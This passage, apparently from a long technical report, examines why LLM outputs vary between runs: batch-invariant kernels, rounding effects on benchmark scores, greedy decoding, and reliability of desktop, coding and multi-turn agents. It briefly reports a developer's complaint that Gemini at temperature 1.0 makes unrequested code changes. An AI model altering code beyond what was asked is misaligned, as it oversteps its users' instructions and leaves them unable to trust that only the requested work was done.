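Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Further splits at later tokens produced the rest of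 the 80 texts.

Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Near-ties are often between two acceptable wordings, and then the variation does no harm. For an agent, though, the same kind of flip can change an action. When Qi and colleagues changed the batch shape for 188 requests that required a function call, the model produced a different call for two of them, or about 1%. A long run can contain hundreds of such calls.

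### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

He's remedy is to rewrite the GPU routines, known as kernels, so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. This property is called batch invariance. Three operations in a standard language model add up long lists of numbers and need the change:

- RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers by the square root of their average square. One core can always process a whole list, even if this leaves other cores idle.
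- Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation. The server can divide the work in one fixed way for all batch sizes, which made He's version about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard routine.
- Attention, through which the model uses information from earlier tokens.

Attention is the hardest of the three. For each new token, the model calculates a weight for every earlier token, multiplies that token's stored list of numbers by the weight, and adds up the results. With 1,000 earlier tokens, each sum has 1,000 terms. The model generates only one token per request at a time, so there are few separate sums, and the GPU has to split each one to keep its cores busy.

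Standard software first works out how many parts it needs and then divides the terms evenly. If it needs four, each core gets 250 terms. On a busier server it might need only two parts of 500 terms, which changes the grouping and therefore the rounding. He fixes the size of the parts instead of their number. With a size of 256, there are always three parts of 256 terms and one of 232. A quiet server can process the four parts at the same time and a busy one can process them one after another, but the groups and the total stay the same.

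The division must also not depend on how much of the text the server has already processed. Suppose a routine works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already stored and 48 new ones to process. If it handles the stored and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48, five in total. If all 128 tokens had arrived together, it would have needed four. He's version adds the new tokens to the store before attention begins, so it uses four blocks in both cases.

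With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. A separate speed test used a smaller version of Qwen3 on one GPU. The normal server answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention routine cut this to 42.

### How much rounding affects scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding can change a benchmark score. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. In their summary, they report "up to 9% variation in accuracy" for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. This figure is the standard deviation across the 12 configurations, 9.15 percentage points, not the gap between the best and worst scores.

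The gap between the best and worst of the twelve configurations must have been considerably larger than 9.15 points, because that figure is the standard deviation of their scores. Twelve scores with that standard deviation must span at least 17.5 points. The test was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points and the gap must have been at least 20 points, or six problems. The reported difference of 9,000 tokens in answer length is also a standard deviation.

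This is an extreme case. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, for the same model and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning. MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
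| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

FP16 is also a 16-bit format, but its steps are eight times finer than BF16's. A small test makes the spread in scores look larger because each problem is a larger share of the total. Long reasoning creates more points where the model's top two tokens are nearly tied, and more text in which the effects can grow.

If a fair coin toss had decided whether the reasoning model got each AIME problem right, the standard deviation of its score would have been 9.1 points. Twelve runs give only a rough estimate, but rounding seems to have moved this score about as much as independent random draws could. The configuration itself mattered much less. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs, the standard deviation across six BF16 configurations was only 0.37 points. A single greedy run in BF16 was in effect one random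 draw, although it looked like a fixed result.

Higher precision makes near-ties much less likely to flip, but the order of addition can still vary. With FP32, about 6% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers still differed in wording somewhere across the 12 configurations. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as stable.

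Batch-invariant kernels make results independent of the batch on one type of GPU with one version of the software, but results can still differ between types of GPU because the hardware itself can group additions differently. These kernels would therefore not necessarily have made all 12 configurations agree.

### What determinism costs in 2026

Both vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, now offer a deterministic mode. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. It supports recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the vLLM team has tested it on several dozen models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six supported attention routines. In this mode, one common routine can't use the cache that saves the server from reprocessing text it has already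 seen. That could add a lot of computation for agents, because each prompt they send repeats the previous one.

SGLang's mode also works above temperature zero. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the server adds noise to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest z_i / T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

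Here z_i and T are the score and temperature as before, and u_i is a number between 0 and 1. If the u_i are random, this procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. SGLang calculates the noise from a number called the seed, so a new seed gives a new draw. With batch invariance, the same prompt and seed always give the same text. Without it, they may not, because two totals can be nearly tied, just as two scores can. So a model sampling at a high temperature can give the same text every time, while a greedy decoder on an ordinary server may not.

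Estimates of how much deterministic mode slows inference vary widely. In 2025, LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) tested both programs on four H100 GPUs with larger models and many loads. It also presented a faster method that keeps most of the standard kernels and holds constant only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch.

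| Measured by | System | Time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | First vLLM version | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 1.34 times on average |
| Qi and colleagues | vLLM | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

The rows are not directly comparable because they come from different models, GPUs and workloads, and the highest figures come from overloaded servers where requests piled up. Determinism can also slow responses for users who don't need it. When Gond and colleagues added one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones in SGLang, the server's total output was about 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 when all eleven were ordinary.

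Detent's figures suggest that most of this overhead comes from how vLLM and SGLang achieve determinism, not from determinism itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the software for its V4 models. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the overhead as minimal.

### What determinism buys

Determinism helps developers debug. If a model produces a strange output once in a thousand requests because of how requests were batched, a developer who sends the same prompt again will probably not see it. With batch invariance, the same prompt reproduces the output every time. DeepSeek also uses deterministic computation during training, where it helps engineers trace sudden jumps in the model's error to their numerical causes.

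Ordinary servers are deterministic once the batch size is fixed, which also makes audits more exact. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers how an inspector could check an AI developer's account of what its computers have been doing, for example under an international agreement. If outputs vary unpredictably, the inspector has to accept approximate matches, which leave room for hidden messages or undeclared computation. If the developer records one extra number for each step of the computation, the inspector can reproduce the output exactly, and the developer doesn't need to use a slower deterministic mode.

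The third benefit is more stable reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program scores them and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One program usually generates the answers and another recalculates the probability of each token for training. If the two programs round numbers differently, training adjusts a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. Xin and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with ordinary software, and its average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 within about 200 steps. When both programs calculated exactly the same probabilities, the reward rose to 0.84. In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse, without requiring exact agreement.

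None of these benefits makes an answer more likely to be correct. Xin and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using greedy decoding at three levels of server load. On the ordinary server, the load changed the wording on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the wording never changed, and the model got the same 84 problems wrong at every load, for an accuracy of 93.6%.

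Rounding did not cause most of the ordinary server's errors either. It got 83 problems wrong at the lightest load, and only 33 answers changed across the three loads, so at least 50 of those errors occurred at every load.

When rounding decides whether an agent succeeds, batch invariance makes the result repeatable but doesn't improve the average success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time because two tokens are nearly tied and only one leads to a solution. Fixing the order of addition makes the agent always pick the same token from the same starting point, but rounding doesn't favour the right one. Over many such tasks, the agent would always succeed on about half and always fail on the rest. Its pass@1 would stay at about 50%, while pass^k would rise to that level and pass@k would fall to it, as for agent B.

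## What happens when sampling is turned off

If sampling causes an agent's failures, greedy decoding should prevent them. Researchers have tried this on exam questions, desktop tasks and conversations. It often helps with short answers, but it makes many reasoning models repeat themselves. In the most direct test on agents, it made two models more reliable and a third less reliable.

### Why greedy decoding can miss a good answer

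Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose an answer can begin with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). The most probable continuation has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but the most probable text that starts with B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If that second text is the right answer, sampling produces it 36% of the time and greedy decoding never does.

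Lowering the temperature without turning sampling off can cause the same problem, because it sharpens the probabilities at each step without accounting for later tokens. Suppose A has two other continuations with a probability of 0.3 each, and B has one other with a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the most likely text starting with A rises from 0.24 to 0.33, and that of the most likely text starting with B falls from 0.36 to 0.30. The text starting with A is now more likely than the one starting with B, even though the ranking of tokens at each step hasn't changed.

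The most probable text can also be wrong. If an agent has to pick one of two settings and has a 55% chance of sampling the wrong one, it succeeds on 45% of runs with sampling and on none with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option. If the same 55% were split among eleven wrong settings at 5% each, the right one would be the most probable at 45%, and greedy decoding would always choose it.

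Whether greedy decoding raises the average score therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent choosing between two options is right 70% of the time on 60 tasks and 30% of the time on another 40. Sampling gets 54 tasks right on average, while greedy decoding gets 60. If the two percentages are swapped, sampling averages 46 and greedy decoding gets 40.

Greedy decoding has scored higher than sampling on most short tests. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the average of 16 to 128 samples per question at a temperature of 1. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, greedy decoding raised the score of GPT-4-Turbo from 84.1% to 89.6% and that of Meta's Llama-3-8B from 31.8% to 58.5%, so sampling caused a large share of the smaller model's errors. But sampling did slightly better for most models on AlpacaEval, a set of fairly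 simple open-ended requests, and better for Llama-3-8B on a multiple-choice test (50.7% against 47.8%).

A correct greedy answer doesn't always reflect better reasoning, as one of their examples shows. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost works out at more than $10 per class. He can miss four classes, because he has to attend at least six. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B got this wrong in 89% of its samples but right with greedy decoding. However, the greedy text calculated a price of $6 per class and subtracted that from the $10 limit, which gives the right number only by coincidence.

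### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

At low temperatures, reasoning models often get stuck repeating the same text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) had open models attempt problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, 20 times each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures, and looping declined as the temperature rose.

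Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the answers of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. If the small model had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop as rarely as the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues therefore trace the loops mainly to errors in what the model learned. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its attempts at the hardest and 13% at the easiest.

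They then reproduced the effect in a simple task. A small model must navigate a network in which five paths lead from a central point and only one reaches the goal. In the training examples, the traveller takes the correct path with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that hasn't learned which path is correct spreads the 0.7 evenly over all five, giving each 0.14. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3, so it becomes the most probable move, and a greedy decoder chooses it every time.

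Suppose the easy move has probability p in the training data and the model can't tell which of n other moves is correct. Each of those n moves then gets probability (1 − p)/n, and greedy decoding picks the easy move once n is greater than (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.3, this happens with three or more paths. Sampling gets the model moving again, but only onto a random path, so its accuracy stayed close to chance in the basic version of this task.

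Loops can also form when no single step is hard to learn. If several moves are equally good, small errors in training make the model give one of them a slightly higher probability, and this happens again in similar situations. Greedy decoding then picks that move every time. On one counting problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because the more often a model has repeated a passage, the higher the probability it gives to continuing it.

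Loops are therefore systematic errors that sampling partly hides. Pipis and colleagues call a higher temperature a "stopgap" because it breaks the loop without correcting what the model learned. Even at high temperatures, the small OpenThinker models wrote much longer answers than their teacher model.

### A setting that users are losing

Companies that make reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) reports that Google tells customers to leave Gemini 3 at the default of 1.0, because lower values can cause loops and make the model worse at math. Some users disagree. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, a programmer complains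 that at 1.0 the model endlessly makes unrequested changes to code.

Several companies have since stopped letting developers choose the temperature on some models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to leave temperature out of a request unless reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't, so their users can't set the temperature. Anthropic dropped the setting with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says that the model, released in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0. Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling different companies' models.

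The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting, and that future generations will reject requests that include it. The Chinese company Moonshot has also fixed the temperature of its K2.6 model, according to its Kimi documentation.

Users of these models can't turn sampling off, but people who run open models on their own hardware still can. Experiments with greedy decoding therefore mostly use open or older models.

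### Desktop agents without sampling

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how turning off sampling affects agents that operate a desktop computer. They gave three of the smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the 361 tasks in OSWorld, with three runs per task. The models first used ordinary sampling, then greedy decoding with batch-invariant arithmetic, which prevents other users' requests from changing the output. In a third condition, each model also wrote a plan for each task in advance and followed it on every run.

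| Model | Setting | pass@1 | pass^3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sampling | 0.329 | 0.222 | 0.107 |
| Qwen | Greedy | 0.293 | 0.166 | 0.127 |
| Qwen | Greedy, fixed plan | 0.313 | 0.219 | 0.094 |
| OpenCUA | Sampling | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.101 |
| OpenCUA | Greedy | 0.259 | 0.180 | 0.079 |
| OpenCUA | Greedy, fixed plan | 0.262 | 0.188 | 0.074 |
| UI-TARS | Sampling | 0.253 | 0.152 | 0.101 |
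| UI-TARS | Greedy | 0.290 | 0.205 | 0.085 |
| UI-TARS | Greedy, fixed plan | 0.264 | 0.169 | 0.095 |

Greedy decoding lowered Qwen's pass^3, the chance that all three runs succeed, from 0.222 to 0.166. It raised OpenCUA's from 0.125 to 0.180 and UI-TARS's from 0.152 to 0.205. All three changes are statistically significant, and each amounts to about 20 tasks. Like Qwen, the coding agent DeepSWE-preview did worse, scoring 11 points lower at temperature zero.

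The last column shows how much outcomes varied across the three runs of each task, and would be zero if the runs always agreed. Turning sampling off reduced this variation by about a fifth for OpenCUA and a sixth for UI-TARS, and increased it for Qwen. So most of the variation remained without random token selection.

The experiment doesn't show where the remaining variation came from, but the desktop is a likely source. If a window opens slightly later on one run, the model receives a different screenshot and may respond differently, even with greedy decoding. Some tasks also use live websites, which can change between runs.

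Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that removing randomness makes it harder for an agent to adapt to small changes on the screen. That could explain Qwen's decline, but it doesn't fit the improvement in the other two models. The simpler explanation is that greedy decoding limits each model to the actions it tends to choose, and these were good more often for OpenCUA and UI-TARS than for Qwen.

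A fixed plan didn't help consistently either. Qwen returned to about its performance with sampling, OpenCUA changed little, and UI-TARS lost most of what it had gained from greedy decoding. The models wrote these plans from the instruction and the first screenshot, before trying anything, so following the same plan each time could mean repeating the same mistake.

To test the effect of the environment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with one run on the normal desktop and two on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557, a significant drop. GPT-5's fell from 0.454 to 0.416, which could be chance, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. The models sampled on both the normal and the altered desktops, so sampling alone doesn't explain Claude's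 extra failures, and the screenshots would still have differed under greedy decoding.

### What clearer instructions change

Some desktop tasks have more than one reasonable interpretation. When asked to make Times New Roman the default font, GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the grading program checked the default for all future documents. When asked to add a note to a slide, Kimi added a comment, but the grading program checked for speaker notes.

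Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite every instruction to state what the grader would check, without adding step-by-step directions. In separate tests, they kept the original instructions but allowed up to five retries. In some of these tests, the agent learned only that it had failed. In others, a simulated user told it what was wrong with the result. The table gives pass^3 for each case.

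| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clear instruction was slightly more reliable than an attempt with a vague instruction and up to five retries. Kimi gained little from clarification and much more from retrying. Specific feedback helped all three models more than a bare failure message did, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gains in the last row. Users can rarely offer such retries, though, because they would need to know after each attempt whether it had succeeded.

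Clearer instructions made success more common but didn't always make runs more alike. The difference between pass@1 and pass^3 fell from 0.122 to 0.105 for GPT-5 and from 0.090 to 0.058 for Claude, but rose from 0.151 to 0.173 for Kimi. Much of the benefit came from fixing failures, including those that had occurred on every run. In one task, the agent had to add an entry about Yann LeCun from Google Scholar to a spreadsheet. Its success rate rose from 0% to 100% once the instruction named the columns and explained which paper to choose.

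That instruction also gave the address of LeCun's profile page, and agents had often got stuck while browsing on this task, so it removed some of the work as well as the ambiguity. The rewriting model had access to the grading program, so the clarified instructions contain information that no ordinary user would think to provide. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 had made the task impossible and 5 had made it trivial.

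In some tasks, the instruction was clear but the grader was faulty. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in a district of Shenzhen, but the grader accepted only a list of exactly three. The clarified version asked for three, and the agents then succeeded on every run. Another task asked the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude turned off the dimming, but the grader checked the setting for how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. Rewording an instruction to match a faulty grader raises the score, but doesn't show that the agent had misunderstood the original.

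These results also don't show directly that clarity matters more than sampling, because the two tests used different models. The determinism test used three smaller open models, and the clarification test used GPT-5, Claude and Kimi. Stronger models may gain more from a clear instruction because they are better able to carry it out. A fair comparison would test the same model on clear and vague instructions, each with and without sampling.

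Some variation remains even when the task is clear, and learning from earlier runs can reduce it. Starting from the clarified instructions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model compare successful and failed runs of each task and write a plan for the next attempts. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.651 and Kimi's from 0.382 to 0.424. Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.632 after the first round, then rose to 0.662 after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often works through code, and that the comparison missed effects that didn't appear on the screen. The comparison also used correct success labels, which an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have.

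### Conversations that start with a vague request

People often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was a problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and who wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take him to get ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time. A second language model played the user.

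Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when the model received the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when it received the whole instruction at once. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved about 95% of the performance achieved with the original instruction, so splitting it had lost little information.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and separated the decline into two parts. Aptitude, the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, fell by 16% on average. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. Models could often still reach the right answer, but their results varied much more from one conversation to the next.

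They then varied the temperature for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with 40 instructions and 20 runs of each. The table shows unreliability in points, where lower is better. Each column heading is the temperature of the model under test, and in the last three rows the simulated user's temperature also varies.

| How the task arrives | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 | GPT-4o at 1 | GPT-4o at 0 |
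|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
| Piece by piece, user at 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Piece by piece, user at 0.5 | 31.7 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 31.8 |
| Piece by piece, user at 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

When the models received the full instruction at once, turning off sampling removed 58% of GPT-4o-mini's unreliability and 84% of GPT-4o's, so sampling explains most of the variation in that setting. When the information arrived piece by piece, turning off sampling removed only about a fifth of GPT-4o's unreliability. GPT-4o-mini improved only when sampling was also turned off for the simulated user.

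Each task is marked right or wrong, so an unreliability of 30 means that roughly 12 of the 40 instructions had a substantial mix of successes and failures over 20 runs. One instruction can move the score by 2.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. The gap between 2.8 and 29.7 for GPT-4o is too large to dismiss for that reason. Like other consistency scores, unreliability is also zero for a model that always fails.

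Laban and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature zero to small numerical differences that grow over a conversation. These differences can also arise when the model is given the full instruction, but those runs nearly always ended with the same result. Rounding may cause the first difference in tokens between two runs, but missing information makes that difference more likely to affect the outcome. For example, a model that hasn't yet been told that the snowballs melt may ask about melting in one run and answer as if they don't melt in another.

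The transcripts support this explanation. Models often proposed a complete solution too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier answers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others, partly because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

Restating everything the user had said in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score across four kinds of task from 59.1% to 76.6%. This closed only part of the gap to the 90.9% it scored when a single opening message contained the same pieces. The two messages contained essentially the same information, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from the conversation before the final message, including the model's own wrong answers. Laban and colleagues advise users to collect all their requirements and start a new conversation.

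### Does the fault lie in the model or the request?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the idea that the models themselves are unreliable. They divide an answer into two steps, working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. A model can carry out each possible request very well and still fail because it puts most of the probability on the wrong one. They argue that when a request is incomplete, the model assumes what an average user would want. It may also treat the user's next message as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. Greedy decoding doesn't help in either case, because the average user's request stays the most probable.

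To test this, Liu and colleagues added a mediator, a separate model call that rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request. The mediator follows rules derived from a few earlier tasks. For each of those tasks, the researchers paired a failed conversation with the full instruction that had worked. They used four of the original six kinds of task and averaged the results over five runs.

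| Model | Full instruction | Piece by piece | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the lost performance and made results more consistent. On a scale where 100 means the best and worst of the five runs always had the same score, GPT-5.2 went from 46.8 to 63.5 with the mediator, compared with 85.4 for full instructions. Helping the model remember facts did much less. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.5 with a memory system and 54.7 with a summary of the conversation.

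Liu and colleagues conclude that the instability came mainly from unclear intent rather than randomness in the model. The improvement in consistency supports this, since the mediator makes the request clearer without turning sampling off. They also argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the information a model needs. That information is missing from the early messages, but by the end of an unsuccessful conversation the user has normally supplied all of it, and the mediator works only because it can reconstruct the request from what the user has said. The model had the information it needed but failed to revise its earlier guesses, and better training might correct that.

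The two accounts therefore have more in common than they seem to. A vague opening message allows several readings, and the model's weakness is that it sticks with the one it picks. Both experiments use simulated users who reveal one fact at a time and rarely object to a wrong assumption. A real user might correct the model sooner or never mention the missing fact.

A model can also ask for clarification before it acts. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely to do this where earlier models would have made assumptions. But it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable guess and continue. OpenAI therefore suggests prompts that tell it to infer what the user wants and finish the job, which reduces interruptions but makes the model guess more often.

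## How much results vary from run to run

Turning off sampling or clarifying an instruction tests one cause of failure at a time. Repeating identical runs many times separates the tasks an agent always fails from those it fails only sometimes. If chance causes most failures, a failed run should often succeed when repeated.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, three researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran coding agents on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of 12 configurations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in total. They used three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent and in the more elaborate R2E-Gym, both at temperature zero and at the temperature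 its developer recommends (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2).

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, plus or minus the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
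| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points between a configuration's best and worst scores would grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the noise. If an agent's scores have the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A new agent that beats an old one by two points on one run each may therefore be no better.

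The researchers calculate how many runs of each agent would settle such a comparison. If σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the true difference, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

runs of each agent. With σ at 1.5 points, that means 9 runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference.

Turning off sampling did not reduce the spread in any of the six comparisons. The spread grew in four, but ten runs give too rough an estimate of the standard deviation to show that the increase is real. The models ran on ordinary servers without batch-invariant arithmetic, so rounding could still cause runs without sampling to differ.

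Greedy decoding never raised an average score by more than half a point, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Without sampling, DeepSWE-preview solved fewer tasks in R2E-Gym, the scaffold its developers trained it in, than the model it was built from. The researchers conclude that random exploration makes this model better at solving problems. Another possible explanation is that it gets stuck in loops at temperature zero, as other reasoning models do. Either way, sampling prevented more of this model's failures than it caused.

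The scaffold made a bigger difference than the temperature for Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

### Runs diverge early, whatever the outcome

The KTH researchers also recorded the token at which two runs of a task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the 5th token with sampling and the 56th without it. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were the 9th and the 32nd. Runs always diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

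One example is a task to change a class called Paginator in Django, a Python web framework. Two greedy runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to one file and searched only that, while the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first run inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program, and the second inserted it correctly.

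The researchers attribute the different outcomes to the change in wording at token 94. The example is consistent with that, but one pair of runs can't establish it, since the first run could have gone wrong later for an unrelated reason. A direct test would restart the agent many times from each of the two wordings and compare the success rates.

Early divergence also can't explain failure by itself, because it happens on nearly every task. Five runs would all have the same outcome, despite taking different paths, on 63% of tasks for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym and 73% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent.

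### How often a rerun succeeds

Two measures describe how much of an agent's failure is due to chance. The KTH paper reports neither, so the values below are new calculations from its published averages.

The first is the chance that a failed run would succeed on a rerun. For a task with success probability p, the chance that one run fails and the next succeeds is (1 − p) × p, or p − p². Averaged over all tasks, this is pass^1 − pass^2, where pass^1 is the same as pass@1. Dividing by the chance that the first run fails gives

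P(rerun succeeds, given a failure) = (pass^1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass^1)

This comes to 0.70 for agent A, whose failures are all bad luck, and 0 for agent B, whose failures always repeat.

The paper's figures for five runs are enough to place the answer in a narrow range. Let x stand for p(1 − p). The chance that five runs of a task have mixed results is

1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5 = 5x − 5x²

Since x can't exceed 0.25, this chance is always between 3.75x and 5x. Averaged over tasks, the chance of mixed results is pass@5 − pass^5, and x is pass^1 − pass^2. So pass^1 − pass^2 is between (pass@5 − pass^5)/5 and (pass@5 − pass^5)/3.75.

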